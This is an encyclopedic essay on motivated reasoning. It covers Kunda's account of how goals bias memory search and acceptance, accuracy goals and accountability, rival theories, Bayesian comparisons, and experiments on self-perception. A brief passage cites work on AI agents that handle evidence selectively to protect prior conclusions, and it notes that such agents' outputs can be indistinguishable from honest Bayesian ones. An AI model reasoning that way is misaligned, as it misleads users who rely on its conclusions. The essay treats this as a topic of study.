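# Motivated reasoning: how goals and values select what an agent believes and reasons about

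## What is motivated reasoning, and what does it select?

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which a person's wish for a particular conclusion affects the steps that lead to it. It is studied mainly in social psychology, though economists, political scientists, philosophers and computer scientists have also taken it up. In *The Mechanics of Motivated Reasoning*, Epley and Gilovich (2016) give the examples of voters who explain away a favoured candidate's weaknesses and dieters who insist that a couple of scoops of ice cream won't hurt. They add that people do not simply believe what they want to believe; some reasoning comes between the wish and the belief.

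Suppose a woman who drinks six cups of coffee a day reads an article reporting that caffeine causes serious disease in women. The claim "caffeine is harmful" is a proposition, a statement that can be true or false. She believes it if she takes it to be true, and she can believe it more or less firmly. She judges the article using her knowledge base, the propositions and rules she can reason from. It might include the propositions that her grandmother drank coffee daily and lived to ninety and that newspapers exaggerate health scares, and the rule that one small study proves little. Items in a knowledge base can be false.

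The woman also has values, things she treats as important across many situations, such as health or independence. A goal is a specific outcome she wants on this occasion. If she has an accuracy goal, she wants the correct conclusion, whatever it is. If she has a directional goal, she wants one particular conclusion, here that her coffee is safe. Ziva Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, counted reasoning under either goal as motivated. Most later writers use "motivated reasoning" only for the directional kind, as do Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) in their review of the field, *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*. A person can have both goals at once. The coffee drinker may badly want her habit to be harmless and also badly want to know whether it is making her ill. Hutmacher and colleagues treat the strengths of the two goals as separate quantities, though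 they acknowledge a rival view that more of one means less of the other.

Kunda tested something close to this case in 1987, using an article about the dangers of caffeine to women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and women showed it only when the article described the risk as serious.

### Attention, retrieval and acceptance

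A directional goal can act at three points, and evidence that it acts at one of them is weak evidence about the others.

Motivated reasoning can influence attention, which determines the propositions the coffee drinker considers at all. She may turn the page when she sees the headline, or go for years without wondering what caffeine does to her. It can also influence retrieval, which determines what she recalls and uses as premises. She may remember her grandmother but not last winter's palpitations. Finally, it can influence acceptance, which determines the propositions she accepts as true. She might read the whole article and remember the palpitations, but still demand stronger proof than she would from an article in praise of coffee.

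Hutmacher and colleagues divide the psychological research in much the same way, into selective exposure to new information, selective retrieval from memory and selective evaluation. Kunda's narrower review leaves out most studies of which people or information someone wants to observe, so it mainly concerns retrieval and acceptance.

The three do not always occur together. People sometimes read hostile material carefully in order to refute it, so close attention to an unwelcome claim does not show that the reader is impartial. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that this makes findings on exposure and memory hard to interpret, since the same wish can lead people to turn towards unwelcome information or away from it. For that reason, they regard evaluation as the clearest case. A person can also use a premise without accepting it, as a lawyer does for a client.

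Selective retrieval alone can badly skew a conclusion. Suppose the coffee drinker knows ten relevant facts about caffeine, six worrying and four reassuring, but only the four reassuring ones come to mind. Her premises are all true and her reasoning from them may be free of mistakes, yet her conclusion is lopsided. Checking her premises for errors wouldn't reveal the problem, because neither she nor the checker is considering the six worrying facts.

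It is less certain whether goals directly affect which beliefs people accept. Several experiments suggest that people shift their beliefs further for welcome news than for unwelcome news, but critics have argued that this asymmetry may be a statistical artefact of the experiments' design. Hutmacher and colleagues also report a proposal by Sommer and co-workers (2024) that goals cannot affect the updating step itself. On that proposal, the coffee drinker's wishes can influence her belief only through how she gathers and weighs evidence, and once she has done both, her belief follows whether she likes it or not.

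### Wishes are wider than values

Kunda used "motivation" to mean "any wish, desire, or preference" about the outcome of a reasoning task. This includes wishes too small for anyone to list among their values, such as wanting a strong trivia partner. In one experiment she reviews, participants who expected to play a history trivia game watched a man perform perfectly in a sample game. Those who expected him to be their partner judged him better at history than those who expected him to be their opponent. In another, participants had a reason to favour whichever answer would spare them from watching a long series of athletic competitions.

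Some psychologists doubt that such wishes affect reasoning on their own. Hutmacher and colleagues cite Carpenter's (2019) argument that specific goals matter only to the extent that they involve a person's self-concept. On this view, the article threatens the woman because she sees herself as a coffee drinker, and the lost pleasure is secondary. Hutmacher and colleagues think self-concept could plausibly predict how strong the effect will be, but they also cite similar biases in simple learning tasks that don't involve the self, and they leave the question open.

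Some computer scientists have narrowed Kunda's idea. Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, cite her on how an agent, meaning any reasoner, human or artificial, selects the propositions it reasons about. They replace wishes about a conclusion with values such as freedom and security, each weighted by its importance to the agent. They grant that an agent may have other reasons to act, but set those aside. Kunda declined to say how a mind represents its motives, which she called a "thorny" issue, but a program needs an explicit representation. Weighted values are attractive partly because they are easy to write down.

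The substitution changes the subject somewhat, because a directional goal already points at a conclusion and a value does not. If the coffee drinker prizes her health, she might resist the article because she would like to think she is healthy, or accept it because she wants to protect herself. To explain which propositions she chooses, we also need to know how she regards each one in light of that value, which Wyner and colleagues represent with a second set of weights. A wish may also last only as long as the trivia game, while a value profile (the full list of an agent's values and weights) describes what the agent cares about in general.

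The model and Kunda's experiments also differ in what the agent selects. The propositions that pass the model's values test are ones the agent finds acceptable, and Wyner and colleagues do not ask whether they are true or whether the agent believes them, whereas Kunda's participants formed beliefs. Results about the model therefore do not carry over to human belief without further argument, and the experiments on people do not by themselves support the model.

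### Neighbouring terms

Philosophers often use "motivated reasoning" as an umbrella term for several phenomena that are still worth distinguishing. The abstract of *Motivated reasoning and the ethics of belief* (2022) gives rationalisation, wishful thinking and self-deception as examples.

Wishful thinking is believing something because one wants it to be true. It can happen without any argument, whereas motivated reasoning in Kunda's sense uses premises and rules that seem to the reasoner to support the conclusion.

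Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, defines confirmation bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways partial to "existing beliefs, expectations, or a hypothesis in hand". It does not require wanting the conclusion to be true, so a hypochondriac who reads every twinge as proof of the disease she dreads shows confirmation bias. The reference entry *Confirmation bias* also lists sources of the bias that involve no motive, such as relying too heavily on the information one met first. Writers do not always separate confirmation bias from motivated reasoning in this way. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) defines motivated reasoning as selective handling of evidence that favors a "prior-supported conclusion", with a goal of protecting what the agent already believes, which makes it nearly the same as confirmation bias.

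*Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016) describes rationalisation as occurring when something that is poor evidence for a conclusion, such as self-interest, leads a person to favour it and then biases the search for justifications. In their example, Dana gets a $20 bill in change by mistake and quickly finds reasons to keep it: the newspaper seller is a fool, and last week's papers were wet. Motivated reasoning includes rationalisation, but also cases where the person has not yet settled on an answer.

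Self-deception has stricter conditions than motivated reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes it, at a minimum, as acquiring and keeping a false belief despite contrary evidence because of some motivation or emotion, perhaps with behaviour that shows some awareness of the truth. Motivated reasoning can end in a true belief. If caffeine is harmless, the coffee drinker who talked herself into thinking so is right, but her reasoning was still motivated.

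### How two honest readers can disagree

Two people can read the same article and come away with different beliefs although neither of them wants anything in particular from it. The standard account of how evidence ought to change belief, Bayesian updating, explains why. A reader begins with a prior belief, the probability she gives the proposition before seeing the evidence. She then revises it by how much likelier the evidence is if the proposition is true than if it is false. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, the probability that the proposition is true divided by the probability that it is false:

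new odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if true ÷ probability of the evidence if false)

Suppose an article like this one is three times as likely to appear if caffeine is harmful as if it is not. Anna has no view beforehand, so she starts with a probability of 0.5 that caffeine is harmful, or odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying her odds by three gives 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. Ben has read several reassuring studies and starts at 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying his odds by three gives 3 to 4, a probability of 3/7, or about 0.43.

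Both have followed the rule correctly, but Anna now thinks caffeine is probably harmful and Ben thinks it probably isn't. The gap between their probabilities has grown slightly, from 0.30 to 0.32. More evidence would bring them closer. A second independent article of equal strength would move them to 0.90 and 0.69, and a third to 0.96 and 0.87. But after one article, an observer who saw only that Ben was less convinced than Anna could easily accuse him of bias.

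A motive can produce the same probability. *The Fake News Effect* (2020) models a motivated reasoner who combines the prior and the evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but also acts as if there had been another signal in favour of what they would like to believe. If this imaginary signal has zero weight, the model reduces to Bayes' rule. Clara, the heavy coffee drinker, starts at 0.5, as Anna did. The article multiplies her odds by three. Her wish works like a second report that is four times as likely if caffeine is safe as if it isn't, so it divides her odds by four. She ends with odds of 3 to 4, a probability of about 0.43, the same as Ben's.

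An investigator couldn't tell Ben from Clara by their final beliefs alone, and would have to know their priors or watch how they reached those beliefs. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* reaches the same conclusion about software agents that analyse evidence. The two processes can produce outputs that look identical, so telling them apart means examining the intermediate steps.

### The dispute before 1990

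The idea that wishes influence thought is much older than any of these models. In *Motivated Thinking*, Molden and Higgins trace its prominence in psychology to Freud's clinical writing of 1905, after which early social psychologists gave drives and goals a leading role. The most productive theory came from Leon Festinger in 1957. He proposed that holding two contradictory cognitions causes an unpleasant state, cognitive dissonance, which people try to reduce by changing one of them. In his classic experiment with Carlsmith, published in 1959, participants had to describe a boring task as enjoyable and exciting. They then rated the task at 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with about −0.45 among participants who had not had to describe it that way. Their attitudes had apparently moved part of the way towards what they had said.

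By the 1980s, as Kunda recounts, researchers had narrowed dissonance theory to hold that dissonance arises only when someone freely chooses an act with foreseeable bad consequences. This suggests that the discomfort comes from a threat to the person's view of themselves as decent and sensible.

Meanwhile, critics had begun to attack the whole motivational approach. Daryl Bem argued that participants in dissonance experiments might just infer their attitudes from their own behaviour. In the 1970s other critics challenged the motivational account of self-serving explanations, in which people credit their successes to ability and blame their failures on luck. They pointed out that a person who expects to succeed has some reason to regard a failure as a fluke, even if she has no need to protect her pride. This became the debate over "hot" and "cold" cognition. Psychologists who favoured hot accounts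 explained judgments by wishes and feelings, while those who favoured cold accounts explained them by prior beliefs and ordinary information processing.

The hot (motivational) side had a fairly good reply on dissonance. In experiments, participants' attitudes shifted only when they felt arousal that they could not attribute to another source, and arousal played no part in Bem's account. Elsewhere, both sides could explain almost any result. In 1982 Philip Tetlock and Ariel Levi concluded that the dispute over how people explain success and failure could not be settled, and Molden and Higgins describe what followed as "an uneasy armistice".

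Kunda thought the dispute had lasted partly because so few researchers had asked how a wish could alter a conclusion. Dissonance researchers had concentrated on what arouses dissonance and neglected the mental processes people use to get rid of it. Exceptions included Elliot Aronson, who in 1968 traced the thoughts by which a smoker might dismiss the idea that smoking is harmful, and Anderson and Slusher (1986), who proposed a two-stage model of self-serving explanations, in which motivation influences which knowledge a person selects and that knowledge then shapes the explanation. Kunda set out to explain how motivated reasoning works in general. In her account, goals work through ordinary memory and inference by influencing which beliefs and rules a person uses.

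## How, on Kunda's account, do goals choose the beliefs a person uses?

Suppose a student wants to believe that she will do well at university. On Kunda's account, this wish is a directional goal, and it leads her to look for supporting reasons. Her memory search is biased, so she recalls more of her past successes than her failures. She also recalls mainly those general beliefs and rules that support the conclusion she wants, perhaps that stubborn people get through hard courses. She then combines what she has recalled into a new belief, in this case that her own stubbornness is just what a degree requires. But she accepts the conclusion she wants only if she thinks her case for it would persuade a dispassionate observer.

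The new beliefs can be about things the person had no wish to believe either way. In the trivia experiment, people who expected to play against the man with the perfect score had a reason to think less of him. They also rated the average student as better at the game, and luck as more important in it, than did people who expected to be his partner. A perfect score is weaker evidence of skill if the game is easy or mostly luck. Apart from that, the man's opponents had no obvious reason to care how much history the average student knows.

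Kunda argues that people reach a desired conclusion only if they can build a justification that seems reasonable, a limit known as the justification constraint. If the student can remember nothing but failed exams, she will have to admit that her prospects are poor. Vague terms leave more room for a favorable justification. Kunda cites a 1989 study by David Dunning and co-workers, who found that people were more likely to rate themselves above average on vague traits, which they could define to suit themselves, than on clear-cut ones. The tendency shrank when the researchers asked them to use a specific definition.

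Kunda draws the same lesson from two studies of dating. In 1976 Ellen Berscheid and colleagues told participants that they would go out with one of three people, then showed them a taped discussion among the three. Participants liked their own future date best. Omoto and Borgida (1988) found no such effect among white men who expected to date a white woman, but those men had learned little about her beyond her tastes in things like food and colours, which Kunda thinks was too little to build a flattering impression from. This explanation is plausible, though the studies differed in other ways.

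The constraint also shows in how far people's attitudes move. Participants who had endorsed a law limiting free speech became less opposed to it than a control group, but they still opposed it. Kunda infers that they consulted some, but not all, of their old attitudes while forming the new one. She concedes that a compromise between wanting a new attitude and wanting to keep the old one would produce the same result. So these results are better evidence for the constraint than for the memory search behind it. More direct research on memory modestly supports the search. Hutmacher and colleagues cite a 1999 meta-analysis in which people remembered congenial information only slightly better, with large differences between studies.

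The student feels that she is being fair. Kunda calls this the "illusion of objectivity", a term she takes from Tom Pyszczynski and Jeff Greenberg. The student's successes really happened, and her theory about stubbornness may be sensible, but she doesn't notice that she has used only part of what she knows. She also doesn't notice that if she had wanted an excuse to drop out, she would have remembered the failures and perhaps decided that stubborn people never ask for help. She might be able to justify opposite conclusions on different days and feel impartial each time.

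### What sets off the search

Kunda based her answer on the dissonance experiments, where attitudes shifted only in people who felt arousal and had no other explanation for it. A tranquilliser that calmed participants also stopped the shift. Kunda suggests that people treat arousal as a sign that something is worrying them. For example, a man who has just made a speech for a bad cause notices that he is tense and infers that he is afraid he was foolish to make it. He then looks for a reason to think he wasn't foolish, such as some merit in the cause.

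If Kunda is right, arousal is only one possible cue. Someone who has just been diagnosed with a deadly disease can know she is worried without a racing heart. Anything else that persuades people they are worried should start the same process. Kunda found one test of this, by Pittman in 1975, in which a confederate remarked that he was nervous about giving a speech against his own views. The remark restored the attitude change among participants expecting electric shocks, who would otherwise have blamed their tension on the shocks. The results for the other participants were hard to interpret.

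Kunda's simplest suggestion is that a goal skews the search merely by making people ask a one-sided question, such as "Am I extraverted?" People who test a hypothesis tend to look for cases that fit it. A 1979 experiment by Snyder and Cantor showed this effect without needing participants to want either answer. Participants read a long description of someone's behaviour and, days later, judged that person's suitability for a job. Those who considered a job for an extravert reported more extraverted facts, and found the person more suitable, than those who considered a job for an introvert.

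Kunda saw that this suggestion, in its strongest form, limits the effect of a wish to the question a person asks. Reasoning from a hope would then work just like reasoning from an expectation. Alternatively, the wish could also affect how the person searches for an answer. A reader who wants to reject a study but finds no fault in its method may go on to ask whether the researcher is incompetent, and then whether the results are weak, until they find a reason to reject it. In 1990, Kunda could not decide between these two accounts. She thought that one-sided questions alone could explain every example she had reviewed.

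### Accuracy goals

Kunda argues that people who want only to be right also select from what they know. They use the beliefs and strategies they consider most appropriate, while people with a directional goal use those most likely to give them the answer they want. To study accuracy goals, experimenters give people more reason to avoid mistakes without making any one answer more attractive.

Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, ran three such experiments with 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers in Israel. They tested three habits: letting first impressions dominate, using ethnic stereotypes to judge the quality of an essay, and staying too close to an initial number when estimating a probability. All three weakened when participants expected others to evaluate their judgements and strengthened under time pressure. *The Freezing and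 Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy* (1985) confirmed the pattern for first impressions with other manipulations, such as making a mistake more harmful to the person being judged.

Philip Tetlock produced accuracy goals by telling people that they would have to justify their views, which he calls accountability. In a simulated murder trial, accountable participants gave no extra weight to the evidence they had seen first. In a 1985 experiment, participants read an essay for or against affirmative action and learned that the experimenter had assigned the author that side. Molden and Higgins report that most readers still thought the essay expressed the author's own opinion, while accountable readers judged the author to be neutral. Kunda notes that when the author had chosen the side freely, accountable readers' judgements were as strong as anyone else's, which suggests that accountability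 doesn't just make people avoid strong statements.

Accountability helps only if people know about it before they see the evidence. In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, Tetlock and Kim (1987) showed participants a stranger's answers to 16 items of a personality test and asked them to predict the answers to 16 more. Participants who knew before reading the answers that they would have to justify their predictions formed more complex impressions, predicted more accurately and had more realistic confidence than participants whose answers were anonymous. Those who found out after reading them did no better than the anonymous group. If accountable people were only trying to look careful, telling them late should have worked too. Kunda concludes that an accuracy goal affects how people take in the evidence, so introducing it afterwards is too late.

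Caring about the truth is not enough to remove bias if a person lacks a better way of reasoning, doesn't recognise it as better, or can't call it to mind. In a 1984 study by Charles Lord and colleagues, telling people to be objective did nothing to stop them judging unwelcome research more harshly, but asking what they would have thought if the same research had found the opposite removed the bias. Careful thinking also takes effort. Molden and Higgins report that people who wanted to be accurate but had no mental capacity to spare relied on social categories, much like people who did not care about accuracy.

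An accuracy goal can even make judgement worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked students to predict the grade average of a student named Robert, whose university had an average of about 3.0. Some learned only that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Others also read that he was cheerful, played tennis now and then, and had never dated anyone for longer than two months. Such irrelevant facts pull predictions towards the average, which psychologists call the dilution effect. The figures below show the predictions' average distance from 3.0, in grade points.

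| | Study hours only | Irrelevant facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Not accountable | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Accountable | 0.62 | 0.11 |

The accountable students gave almost no weight to the one useful fact they had. Their written thoughts suggest that this was because they were working hard to use every fact they were given. One decided that Robert's short relationships showed emotional instability, which would hurt his grades, and another that his cheerfulness showed superficiality. Again, simple caution doesn't explain the result, because accountable students made more extreme predictions than the others when the added facts were relevant and pointed the same way. But the complexity of their thinking accounted for only part of the effect, so something else was probably also involved.

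The result is consistent with Kunda's account, on which an accuracy goal leads people to use the strategies they believe are best. These students evidently believed that good judges use all the information they have.

### Three rival accounts

Arie Kruglanski, Freund's co-author, also holds that goals affect which information people consider, but he thinks they do so mainly by affecting when people stop looking. People generate hypotheses and check them against evidence until they "freeze" on an answer. Fear of being wrong makes them freeze later. Wanting a particular answer makes them freeze sooner if they like their current hypothesis and later if they don't.

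As Kunda reads Kruglanski's model, people with different goals go through essentially the same sequence of thoughts but stop at different points, so two people with opposite wishes should begin with the same considerations. On Kunda's own account, their thoughts can differ from the first memory onwards. One finding favours her on this point, since people led to think well of introversion were more likely to recall an introverted episode first. But her account also allows goals to affect how long people think, so it covers nearly everything Kruglanski's does and is harder to refute.

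Other evidence fits Kruglanski's view better. Molden and Higgins describe experiments in which people given extra work were much less critical of unwelcome evidence. This makes sense if people reject such evidence mostly because they think about it longer than they would about good news. Hutmacher and colleagues call this the "quantity of processing" view and contrast it with Kunda's emphasis on the kind of processing. They see no reason why both can't be true. Kunda could add that building a justification also takes effort, so a busy person may not manage it.

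Kruglanski's model also covers a motive that Kunda mentions only in a footnote, the wish for an answer, whatever it is. In a 1993 study of mock jurors, people with a strong need for closure who had already read a legal analysis wanted a discussion partner they could easily persuade, and they held to their first view. Those who had not read the analysis, and so had no view to hold to, preferred a persuasive partner and moved towards that partner's opinion. Neither of Kunda's two kinds of goal describes someone with this need well, because she is seeking neither the truth nor a particular verdict.

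Pyszczynski and Greenberg's 1987 model is closer to Kunda's. It treats self-serving explanation of success and failure as hypothesis testing. A wish to protect one's self-esteem can affect which hypotheses a person thinks of, which rules of inference she applies, what she counts as evidence or how she weighs it. Kunda thought a biased search of memory could produce all of these effects, even when self-esteem is not at stake. Her model adds that people construct supporting beliefs, as the trivia players did when they formed a new opinion of the average student. In Pyszczynski and Greenberg's model, the wish also influences reasoning after the question has been asked, for example by suppressing contrary evidence. Kunda treats this later influence as a possibility that still needs testing. Pyszczynski and Greenberg also expected a strong accuracy goal to weaken the effect of a directional goal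 when a person has both, and Kunda's model differs on this point.

The political scientists Milton Lodge and Charles Taber argue that feeling comes before the search for considerations. A politician's name automatically calls up a stored liking or dislike before conscious thought, and that feeling makes considerations that match it easier to retrieve. A voter can then reason in her candidate's favour without having formed a goal of defending him. If they are right, the bias should appear very early in the process and persist even in people who sincerely try to be even-handed.

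Kunda holds that a feeling starts motivated reasoning only through what the person takes it to mean. The dissonance experiments support her, since participants who attributed their arousal to something else, such as a pill, changed their attitudes less. But those participants felt a vague tension whose source was unclear. A voter who dislikes a politician knows what the feeling is about and is unlikely to mistake it for the effect of a pill. The experiments are therefore only weak evidence against Lodge and Taber's account of political reasoning.

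### Wanting the truth and wanting a particular answer

Kunda suspected that people often deceive themselves more when being wrong would do them more harm. A person with more to lose from a mistake thinks harder, and if she also wants a particular answer, the extra thought may go into defending it. Someone with an odd mole has strong reasons both to find out whether it is cancer and to believe that it isn't. She may study the subject closely and come away with a better argument for not seeing a doctor. Kunda wrote in 1990 that nobody had seriously tried to test this idea.

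Kunda's evidence was suggestive at best. Berscheid's participants paid more attention to their future date than to the other two people and remembered more about them, which suggests they had an accuracy goal, yet they were still biased in the date's favour. But research on persuasion had found that people with a personal stake in a policy were more swayed by strong arguments for it than people without one, even when the policy was unwelcome, so careful thought evidently turns up inconvenient facts as well as excuses. Kunda replied that most of these persuasion studies never compared people with opposite wishes, so they could not have detected a bias.

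Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, reported a related experiment the year before Kunda's paper. They asked 325 participants about capital punishment and three other disputed policies, varying whether participants listed their thoughts before or after stating a position and whether they expected to justify their opinions to another participant. They scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Among people who had not yet stated a position, expecting to justify their opinions to someone whose views they didn't know raised the average score from 1.56 to 2.05. Among people who had already stated one, it lowered the average from 1.64 to 1.39. Stating a position made no difference to complexity when people did not expect to defend it.

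The same demand made uncommitted participants more self-critical but committed ones more one-sided. This resembles Kunda's conjecture but isn't quite a test of it, because the committed participants may have been preparing to avoid looking foolish in a conversation rather than trying to be right. Their thinking also became simpler, whereas Kunda predicted that they would think more thoroughly and so build a better defence. Although most of them were liberals, the accountable ones listed no more liberal thoughts than the unaccountable ones.

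Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He said accountability helps only when people expect to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) likewise warned that accountability is "no panacea" for the failures of intelligence agencies.

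Later experiments have tested accuracy goals against directional ones more directly, and their results mostly go against Kunda. Hutmacher and colleagues cite work from 2014 to 2023 in which incentives for accuracy, or reminders to be accurate, reduced motivated reasoning to some degree. On this evidence, a modest push towards accuracy usually helps. But Kunda was writing about people with a great deal to lose, and an incentive in an experiment is small compared with a fear of cancer, so these results do not settle the case of the mole.

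Researchers also disagree about whether better thinkers are less prone to motivated reasoning. Some find that people with better scientific reasoning or more open-minded habits of thought show less of it. Others find that such people use their skill to rationalise what they already believe. Hutmacher and colleagues report both results and do not choose between them. Neither result tests the conjecture, because being able to think well is different from wanting to be right. The second does show that better thinking can serve a worse conclusion, which is the conjecture's central idea.

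A direct test would give some people a reason to want one answer and others a reason to want the opposite, then make errors more consequential for half of each group. The gap between the two groups' conclusions would measure bias. If Kunda is right, the gap will be wider when errors are more consequential, and if Pyszczynski and Greenberg are right, it will be narrower. The result may well depend on the evidence, since more thought helps people find support for the answer they want when the evidence is ambiguous but makes clear evidence harder to miss.

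### When the reasoning starts and stops

Researchers still can't predict which wish will set off motivated reasoning in a given person. Hutmacher and colleagues discuss a proposal to look for the worldviews and identities behind specific opinions, such as opposition to a climate policy. This would explain why the same people resist evidence on several apparently unrelated subjects, and might also explain why more information often fails to persuade them. For example, a conservative may respond better to an appeal to protect God's creation than to a lecture on the limits of economic growth. But some conservatives strongly favour climate policies, and for them political identity would predict the wrong bias. The link between worldview and opinion also varies between countries.

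It is just as hard to predict when motivated reasoning will stop. The justification constraint implies that people give up a belief when they can no longer justify it to themselves, but it does not let us predict how much contrary evidence that takes. Research by David Redlawsk and co-workers in 2010 suggests that there may be an "affective tipping point", at which people faced with overwhelming evidence feel compelled to change their minds. Carpenter has proposed that people reason from their wishes only as far as the practical demands of everyday life allow. For example, a runner's belief that she is exceptionally talented may keep her training through the winter, but it is much harder to maintain once she starts entering races.

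## What did experiments find about biased search for memories and rules?

To test whether a wish affects what people remember, experimenters first have to create the wish. In 1989, Ziva Kunda and Rasyid Sanitioso did this by having students read that either extraversion or introversion leads to academic success, and try to explain why that might be. The students then rated their own personalities in what they took to be a separate study. Those who had read that extraversion helps rated themselves as more extraverted than those who had read that introversion helps. Kunda thought they wanted to have whichever trait would help them succeed at university.

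They might instead have been claiming any quality the experimenter praised. Kaufmann, Sojo and colleagues describe a test of this in *Implicit and explicit Motivated Self-Perception as hypothesis-driven self-construal*. Students read that a trait helped police officers succeed, a career of little interest to them. They rated the trait as desirable, but their ratings of themselves did not change.

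### Searching memory

In 1990 Sanitioso, Kunda and Geoffrey Fong used the same method to study memory. In one experiment, students listed things they had done that showed how outgoing or shy they were. Those who had read material favouring introversion were more likely to begin with an introverted memory and listed more introverted memories overall. In another experiment, the researchers timed students as they recalled memories of each kind. Students who had read material favouring introversion recalled introverted memories faster, and extraverted ones more slowly, than students who had read material favouring extraversion.

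Neither experiment would be very convincing alone. A student who wants to look like an introvert can leave parties off his list even if he remembers them, though he would find it harder to fake how quickly memories come to mind. Unwelcome memories might also upset people and slow them down, but that would not explain why the lists had different contents. Kunda argues that a biased search explains both results better than these alternatives do. She adds that participants in such studies typically produced their memories before anyone asked what they thought of themselves, so they were probably not defending an answer they had already given.

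Hazel Markus and Kunda had also measured speed, in a 1986 study that made participants feel either extremely unique or extremely ordinary, both of which people dislike. Those who had just felt unique were then relatively quick to agree that words suggesting ordinariness described them, and those who had felt ordinary were relatively quick to accept words suggesting uniqueness. Kunda infers that they had already been looking for evidence of the trait they wanted, so it came to mind easily. This evidence is less direct than that from the introversion experiments, because participants judged adjectives and did not report memories. Thinking about one extreme may also bring the other to mind, even in people who have no wish to see themselves that way.

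Wishes may also affect people's memory of how often they did something. In a 1981 study by Michael Ross and colleagues, people who had come to believe that toothbrushing was bad for them reported less recent brushing than people who believed it was good for them. Sherman and Kunda found the same for caffeine in 1989. But few people keep count of such things, so someone who now thinks brushing is harmful may infer that he can't have done it often, without searching his memory. Kunda finds this explanation plausible for the toothbrushing study, where the researchers took care that participants wouldn't notice their change of attitude, and less plausible for the caffeine study.

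Kaufmann and colleagues later repeated the introversion test with 127 psychology students in Australia. Each student read a short summary of an invented study linking either introversion or extraversion to success. On average, 39.5% of the memories listed by the introversion group were introverted, compared with 24.2% in the extraversion group. Even the introversion group listed mostly extraverted memories. The gap between the groups is about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. The introversion group also rated themselves as more introverted, at 5.31 on a ten-point scale compared with 4.68, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

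The same students took a speeded test that measured how strongly they associated themselves with words like "quiet" and "sociable". Those who had read material favouring introversion associated themselves more strongly with introversion (2.53) than with extraversion (1.98). The others' two scores were close, at 2.33 and 2.19.

This is a fairly good replication of the 1990 finding, though its design is weaker in one respect. The students rated their personalities before they listed any memories, so some may have looked for examples to support their ratings. There was also no group that read about neither trait, so although the two groups remembered different things, we can't tell which of them, if either, departed from what it would normally have remembered.

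Follow-up studies extended the result to the quality of memories. In *Motivational influence on the quality of memories*, Brunot and Sanitioso (2004) looked at general memories, such as often staying in at weekends, rather than memories of one particular evening. People recalled more of these general memories for the trait they wanted to have, which makes the trait look typical of them. Kaufmann and colleagues also cite findings that such memories feel easier to recall and more often come from a first-person viewpoint. Sanitioso was an author of all these follow-ups, so the replication by a separate group is especially useful.

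These effects may be specific to memories of oneself. Other research has tested how well people remember information that suits their preferences. Hutmacher and colleagues report that selective memory often does not play a prominent role there, citing a 2022 study and the older meta-analysis. The difference might arise because people have far more to choose from in a lifetime of behaviour than in an article they have just read, but nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

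It is also unclear how much the wish itself biases the search. In a 1989 study, Sanitioso asked some people whether they were extraverted and others whether they were introverted. The first group recalled more extraverted things about themselves and judged themselves more extraverted, although nobody had praised either trait. People seem to search one-sidedly even when they have nothing at stake. Asher Koriat and colleagues found in 1980 that asking people for reasons against their answers to general knowledge questions lowered their confidence, while asking for reasons in favour left it unchanged, presumably because they had already thought of such reasons. So the students who read a case for introversion may only have asked themselves a one-sided question, which was Kunda's own simplest suggestion.

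### How far the search can take people

If people reach conclusions by consulting their memories, those memories should also limit how far their conclusions can shift. In one of the 1990 experiments, the researchers selected extraverts and introverts in advance. Both groups described themselves as more extraverted after reading that extraversion is beneficial. But whichever trait they had read about, the extraverts still rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did. Kunda also reports a 1989 study by Dunning, Story and Tan, in which participants attended a training session that presented social skills as the route to success in business and played down task skills. Afterwards, they thought more highly of their own social skills and less highly of their task skills, but the largest average shift was 4.3 points on a 100-point scale.

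Judgements of other people have similar limits. In William Klein and Kunda's trivia experiment, the players who expected to face the man with the perfect score still rated him as better than average. In Omoto and Borgida's study, white men who expected to date a white woman liked her no better than other men did. They seem to have paid more attention to the sparse facts about her, so indifference doesn't explain the result. White men who expected to date a Black woman rated her lower than men who expected only a brief meeting did. Kunda suggests that the two groups may have differed in how willing they were to express prejudice.

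People also seem to give up a flattering belief when they have no excuse for keeping it. Thomas Gilovich found in 1983 that fans of a losing team regained faith in it when someone pointed out a fluke that might have decided the game. When there had been no fluke, they thought less of the team's talent. Fans of the winning team hardly reacted to the fluke. The two sets of fans probably had different opinions of the teams before the game, so this is not clean evidence that their wishes shaped their beliefs, but it does illustrate how much a believer may depend on having an excuse.

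The most famous example of a limited shift is Festinger and Carlsmith's (1959) experiment in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*. Students paid $1 to praise a boring task rated it only 1.35 out of a possible 5. Those paid $20 gave ratings close to the control group's, supposedly because the money gave them a good enough reason for what they had said.

Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of payment. In a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, students who opposed a campus alcohol ban wrote arguments for it. Those who felt free to refuse changed their attitudes more than those who were simply told to write. The difference was 2.4 standard deviations, compared with less than 0.5 for a typical effect in social psychology, but each condition had only ten students.

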